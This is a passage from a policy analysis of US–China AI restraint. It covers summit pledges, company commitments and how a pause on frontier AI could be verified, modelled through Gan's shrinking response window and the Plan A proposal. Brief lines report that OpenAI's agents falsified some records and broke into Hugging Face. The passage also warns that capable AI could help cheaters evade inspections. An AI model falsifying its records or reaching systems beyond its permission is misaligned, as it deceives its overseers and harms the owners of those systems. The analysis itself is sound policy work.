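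This would go further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account called for human control of AI but did not mention limits on military systems. The same article asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

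By the tests above, this is a weak commitment. If one army let software choose its targets after a general had approved the campaign, its government could claim to have kept its word, and the other side would have no text to prove otherwise. The understanding may still help officers in either country who want to resist automation, since they can now cite their own president.

Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

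### Statements that pull the other way

At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and would not permit rules that destroyed its potential, according to VOA. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call to keep AI under human control. Trump had already promised in September not to put "brakes" on AI.

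These statements are compatible with narrow guardrails agreed between two governments, and Trump may be objecting only to a global regulator. But a Chinese official estimating *q*, the chance that the United States would restrain its developers, has several times heard the president rule out slowing down and has heard him mention guardrails once. The official would sensibly estimate that *q* is low, which gives China a reason to race.

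American actions suggest the same thing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Chip controls could become a bargaining tool, like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, if the United States offered to relax them in return for verified restraint. Without such an offer, Beijing is likely to see them as part of the race.

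China's declarations sound more cooperative. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls for AI to always remain under human control, and its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) supports international cooperation through the United Nations. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi also called for "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

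However, neither Chinese document offers to stop or slow any kind of development, even if the United States did the same. The 2023 initiative also objects to countries that use technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt the supply of AI technology, which fits China's interest in ending the chip controls. A government that is behind in chips gives up little by asking for global rules. China could hold these positions because it sincerely wants restraint or because it wants to slow the leader down, so they should not change an American official's estimate of its intentions very much.

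The United States and China have found it easiest to agree at the United Nations on measures that are not binding. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two such resolutions by consensus, an American one on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries to use AI. The two countries disagree about how much authority international bodies should have over AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun, quoted by Yeni Şafak, wants the UN to have a central role.

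In a more useful declaration, a government would name an activity, such as publishing the weights of models that can help design pathogens, and promise to forbid it as long as the other country did too. Both governments could make this offer without trusting each other much, because anyone can see published weights. A promise to limit secret training would be far harder to believe.

### Whether domestic law strengthens an offer

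A government that offers "we stop if you stop" must be able to stop its own companies. In late 2026, the United States had no law written for this purpose. Its June order against Anthropic did not stop the company from training new models, and the White House accord is voluntary. Until Congress passes such a law, a Chinese negotiator can reasonably ask whether an American promise to stop would bind American companies.

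Law can also make a promise last. The 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme was a political commitment that the Senate never approved as a treaty, and Trump could withdraw from it in 2018. A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, which is hard to achieve, but other countries would know that an agreement with that much support was less likely to be abandoned after the next election.

On the other hand, a country that has already restricted its companies by law may have nothing left to trade. If the United States unconditionally capped its developers, China could benefit without giving anything in return. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), Robert Putnam describes another effect of domestic constraints on bargaining. A negotiator whose legislature would reject most deals can credibly demand better terms, as Schelling had noticed, but the same constraint makes the talks more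 likely to fail.

The history of CFCs gives some support to both sides. The United States banned them in most aerosol cans in 1978, but European governments did much less for several years, so the American example alone was not enough to make them follow. But the ban left American manufacturers facing stricter rules than their foreign competitors. By 1986 the industry's main lobby group supported international limits, partly to avoid further rules that applied only at home, as the chief American negotiator describes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (Benedick 1991). Similarly, an AI company that must pay for tests in California and New York could come to want its competitors in Shanghai to face the same requirement.

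Congress could avoid most of the disadvantage by making strict limits conditional. For instance, a law could forbid certain training runs once the president certifies that China has an equivalent ban, and lapse if China lifts its ban. That would show that the United States had the power and the intention to stop, without committing it to stop alone. Duties such as protecting model weights from theft need no such condition, because a country gains from them whatever its rival does.

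The Chinese government can restrain a Chinese company quickly, which makes it better able than Washington to carry out a deal. But no Chinese court is likely to stop the Communist Party from reversing a policy, so a Chinese statute is weaker evidence of the government's future behaviour than one that independent judges would enforce against the government.

### Company pledges

AI companies face the same temptation to race, and their pledges have been just as hard to rely on. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It changed this promise in February 2026 and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

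Anthropic's old promise was unconditional, and such a promise can hold back an honest company while its rivals race ahead. Anthropic avoided this by rewriting the promise. Only its reputation had bound it, and it evidently decided that criticism would harm it less than a pause. Anyone who had relied on the promise now has a reason to discount the company's other voluntary commitments.

The new version may be easier to keep, but it gives competitors no reason to restrain themselves. Its condition depends on Anthropic's lead rather than a rival's conduct, so a rival cannot oblige Anthropic to stop by stopping first. OpenAI's *Charter* (2018) comes closer to a conditional offer. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified,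 and it has never acted on the promise. Its Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, instead allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

The pledges of September 2026 were more promising. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

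A company can admit evaluators without falling behind, so Anthropic risked little by going first. If the evaluators have real access, they can also give each company some evidence of what the other is doing, which could later make a promise to give up more believable. Schelling recommended dividing a large bargain into small steps for a similar reason. If one party cheats early, the other loses little, and both can expect further steps as long as they comply.

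The pledges would mean more if they included dates and named who would have access to what. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories of the White House accord have since accepted some deadlines, including one to hire an external auditor by the end of December. Journalists can check in January whether a company has met that deadline, but would find it hard to tell whether it has paced frontier AI development.

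Antitrust law makes it harder for companies than for states to agree to slow down. It treats many agreements to limit output as harmful to customers, so competitors that agree to delay their products may break the law. American companies that want to offer to stop if their competitors stop may therefore need the government to permit the agreement or impose the limit itself. Even then, an American rule can reach developers in China only indirectly, through limits on their access to chips or a deal with Beijing.

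## Checking compliance before the response window closes

A deal between the United States and China to restrain AI would need *verification*, meaning that each side checks by inspection, measurement or intelligence that the other is complying. The checks have to be early as well as accurate. Suppose inspectors prove that a country secretly trained a forbidden model, but only after the country has had it for six months and used it to get into its rival's military networks. By then the rival can do little about it, even with proof of the violation.

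A state's *response window* is the time it has to act after a secret breach, before the cheat's gain is decisive. For some weapons this window used to be long. Between the world wars, a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so a government that learned of an illegal one had time to respond. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that the naval treaties of that period had no inspections because spies and press reports were enough. By contrast, a secret AI training run could finish in months, with little to see from outside.

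### What inspectors could see

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to track than ideas. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) therefore looks at how governments track nuclear material. Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons declare how much material they hold and where, and international inspectors check these declarations. The inspectors rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites.

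The record of checking compliance with nuclear treaties is encouraging but limited. In each of the three kinds of treaty Baker studies, the strongest system of checks has had no known major failure, but it faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. Weaker systems did worse, including one that focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

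For AI, inspectors could start at the chip factories. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* points out that only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips, because rogue data centres look difficult to find once they are built.

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what the chips are running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls a program that runs on a group of computers a *workload*, and the same chips can switch from one workload to another. Baker hopes that mechanisms built into the chips could show whether a training run followed the rules without revealing the developer's data or code, but says this needs more research.

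| What an agreement might limit | How inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Follow them from the factory and count them | Smuggled chips, and older ones that nobody traced |
| Data centres | Visit declared sites, look for others by satellite | Small or disguised sites |
| Large training runs | Examine records and mechanisms in the chips | A run split between sites or disguised as customer service |
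| Algorithms | Interview researchers, require them to publish | A discovery that a few people keep to themselves |
| Copies of weights | Audit the developer's security | A stolen copy on a disk |

The last two rows are the most troublesome. A better algorithm reduces the number of chips a given model needs, so a limit that catches every dangerous training run this year may miss some next year. A stolen model needs no training run, so inspectors might notice it only if the thief used many chips to run it.

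AI could also help violators evade detection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand highly capable AI. Inspectors could not simply trust records kept by an AI system, since OpenAI's agents falsified some of theirs.

Baker concludes that with enough preparation, the difficulties would be no worse than those governments overcame for nuclear weapons. One way to prepare is to set up an incomplete system early and give it the legal powers to expand. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones, and a government that waits for a crisis before it starts training chip inspectors will lose part of its response window to that training.

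### What openness gives away

A country with no forbidden weapons may still refuse inspections, because inspectors see other things too. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, for an agreement to work, inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating that it isn't worthwhile. They also must not reveal so much that the inspecting country would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement.

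Suppose inspections would need a 60% chance of catching a country that cheats to deter it from cheating, but any inspections with more than a 40% chance would expose the country's defences. Then no level of inspection works, even though both countries would prefer a deal to an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman think this happened with Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them. But he also lived in them, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

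Negotiators have sometimes found a way round the problem. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections almost anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether each missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing details of the others. The two countries signed a treaty in 1987.

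*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applies the same trade-off to military AI. Data centres hold customers' records and the weights of valuable models, and some may also do military work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, acknowledges that its checks could leak sensitive information. The risk may be greater than under a treaty covering only chips, because the draft would also restrict dangerous research, so inspectors would need to know what scientists were working on. An outside inspector trusted by both governments could reduce the risk by reporting only whether a country was complying.

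In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible without this conflict between openness and security, however slow the response to cheating. If inspectors spotted a breach at once, both countries would be where they would have been without an agreement. For AI, that conclusion also requires assuming that a race after the pause would be no faster than a race before it.

### Why the window shrinks while both sides comply

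Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, drops that assumption. The economist, whose work on risk ceilings concerned a single country's rules, here models a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. If *F* is the leader's capability and *F*<sub>B</sub> the follower's, then

rate of change of *F*<sub>B</sub> = own research + *δ* × (*F* − *F*<sub>B</sub>)

The last term is *diffusion*, the spread of knowledge from the leader to the follower. Each month, diffusion closes a share *δ* of the gap between them. In Gan's main example, *δ* is 10.6%, and diffusion initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. The follower's own research gets faster as its computing power grows and its models improve.

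In a simplified version with round numbers, suppose the leader stops when it is 60 points ahead, and the follower at first gains 10 points a month, 8 from diffusion and 2 from its own research. The follower needs about 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would take at that initial speed, because diffusion weakens as the gap closes. After six months it is still about 19 points behind and gaining fewer than 5 a month.

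Suppose both countries pause and keep their word. The gap stays at 60 points, but both go on buying chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that began to cheat after two years would therefore gain 8 points a month from its own research instead of 2, and diffusion would still add 8 a month at first. It would catch up in about five months.

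Gan's full model gives similar figures. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two, even though nobody has cheated and the leader is as far ahead as before. The leader has to detect a breach and restart its own programme within that time. Inspections that take ten months to find a breach would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

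### When monitoring costs more than the pause is worth

Faster detection would make up for a shorter window, but governments have to be willing to pay for it. Gan gives each country the following invented payoffs.

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

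This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. With monitoring, a country caught cheating in time gets only 1.0, because the other country restarts and both race. If the chance of being caught in time is *p*, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*p*. Cooperating yields 2.5, so cheating is no better once *p* reaches about 32%.

Let *m* be the rate per month at which inspectors would discover a breach, and *w* the response window in months. The chance of discovering the breach in time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *mw* is 0.383. Halving the window therefore doubles the discovery rate that the countries need.

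Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, measured in the same units as the payoffs. A country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so it will pay for monitoring only up to that amount. Together the two conditions are

0.383/*w* ≤ *m* ≤ 1.5/27

No value of *m* satisfies both unless *w* is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the leader can restart immediately, the response window equals the follower's catch-up time. (Gan simply assumes a 12-month window for catching a leader that cheats.)

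| Month of the pause | Response window | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.70 | No |

The response window is 6.89 months long at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections. The month when this happens changes considerably when Gan changes the inputs.

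| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

The calculation stops applying at month 31.8, but this does not mean that cooperation fails then. The pause in the example lasts 36 months, and by month 31.8 a cheater could no longer catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

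Matched safety research works differently from cheaper monitoring. It makes the pause safer, and therefore more valuable, but does not slow down a cheater. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, it cuts the probability of catastrophe by about a third. Applying the same cut to the payoffs raises the value of a mutual pause from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and justifies spending more on inspections, so a response window of 5.44 months is enough. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

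### How far to trust the dates

The payoffs come from the values placed on survival and strategic control, and Gan says no evidence guides those values. The other inputs are illustrative too, and several are the same AI Futures Project judgements that Gan used before. This paper has not been peer reviewed either. The exact months therefore mean little outside the example.

The result also depends on how dangerous governments think a race would be. The payoffs are based on a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the scenario Gan uses for the rest of the model has an 80% chance. At that level, a leader that discovered cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join the race, and the follower would know it. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race less deadly. Cooperation is then worthwhile only from month 6.1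 to month 10.4.

Another assumption is that a follower gains a decisive advantage if it cheats and overtakes a leader that has stopped advancing. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out all 36 months, the leader would fall behind but still reach the most advanced level first. Cheating would then help the follower only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, for instance for attacking the leader's networks.

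Governments may be uneasy even if deterrence works. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of getting away with it. Keeping that chance below 10% at the start of the pause would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. Gan also assumes that every finding is true, but a false alarm could restart the race.

The costs in the model cover inspectors and equipment but not the secrets that inspections expose. Suppose this exposure takes away 0.5 (an invented figure), a third of what each country gains from the pause. The critical window then rises to 10.3 months, and cooperation ends before month 6. Even this estimate is optimistic if Coe and Vaynman are right that exposure can rule out a deal altogether.

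Gan's model has only two countries, and the problem gets worse the more alike they are. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so at the standard monitoring cost the agreement could not begin. The model leaves out repeated renewals, which could help because a country that cheats today would lose the benefits of future agreements.

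These changes do not alter the direction of the effect. In every variation Gan tries in how similar the rivals are, any window that exists at the start is shorter by month 24.

### Plan A's five-year pause

The AI Futures Project published a proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. As Gan describes it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Both countries declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training takes place only in audited clusters, and researchers work in the open.

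A five-year pause is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example, but computing power grows more slowly during Plan A's pause. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quotes growth of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude (26% to 100%) a year from 2034, whereas Gan assumes 300%. In Gan's example, cooperation ends once computing power has grown about ninefold. That would take between three and nine and a half years at Plan A's rates, and just under five at the middle rate. The conversion is rough because Gan's example pauses at a much lower level of capability, but it suggests that a five-year pause is not too long by itself.

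Other parts of Plan A would shorten the window. Researchers would have to make their algorithms public, and China would nearly catch up with the United States in computing power, so the two countries would become more alike. By 2040, other countries would own 45% of the computing power, so a deal between two governments would no longer be enough.

Undeclared chips would matter as well. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives the team's view that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. But during a pause, the open projects would not be advancing. In Gan's model, research speed scales with the square root of computing power, so a government that hid 1% as much computing power as the leader had could do research at a tenth of the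 leader's speed, not far below the 13% that Gan assumes for the follower.

Forethought expects the response window to become far shorter than in Gan's examples. It cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the computing power would make runaway AI improvement about five times as fast. Computing power would grow about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040, so runaway improvement that would have taken a year in 2030 could take less than a day if an agreement broke down in 2040. OpenAI needed nine days to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, which would be fast enough for a window of several months but too slow for a window of one day.

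Plan A is designed to make a country that cheats lose its computing power. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada, where the United States could destroy them. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, rates the collapse of the deal as a bigger risk than secret projects, and supports letting computing power grow only if such measures are ready in advance.

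Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and expect to lose its own, or it could keep its data centres and race. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, which by then would be most of the physical economy. A few days of hesitation could be too long. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would conflict with the understanding Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 about keeping humans involved in major military operations.

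### Limiting computing power instead

The window shrinks in Gan's model because computing power grows, so an agreement that stopped this growth would keep the window from shrinking further. Catch-up time would stay at about 12 months, well above the critical 6.89, for as long as the limit held. Inspectors would already be counting chips at the factories, and a ban on making more chips would be easier to check than a ban on new algorithms.

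In the model, such a limit doesn't reduce safety, because safety research depends on its share of computing power, not the total. In practice, having fewer chips would probably hinder safety research. Forethought also accepts that gaining capability from more computing power is probably safer than gaining it from new algorithms. With more computing power, developers could run very large models whose reasoning people can read, instead of smaller models whose reasoning people can't. Secret projects could also get hold of leaked algorithms more easily than data centres.

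Forethought still leans towards limiting hardware first because it preserves option value. If the limit was a mistake, countries could lift it and build more data centres, though this would take time. If they built the data centres first and then found they could not detect cheating quickly enough, they would have to destroy some of the most valuable property in the world to get the longer window back.
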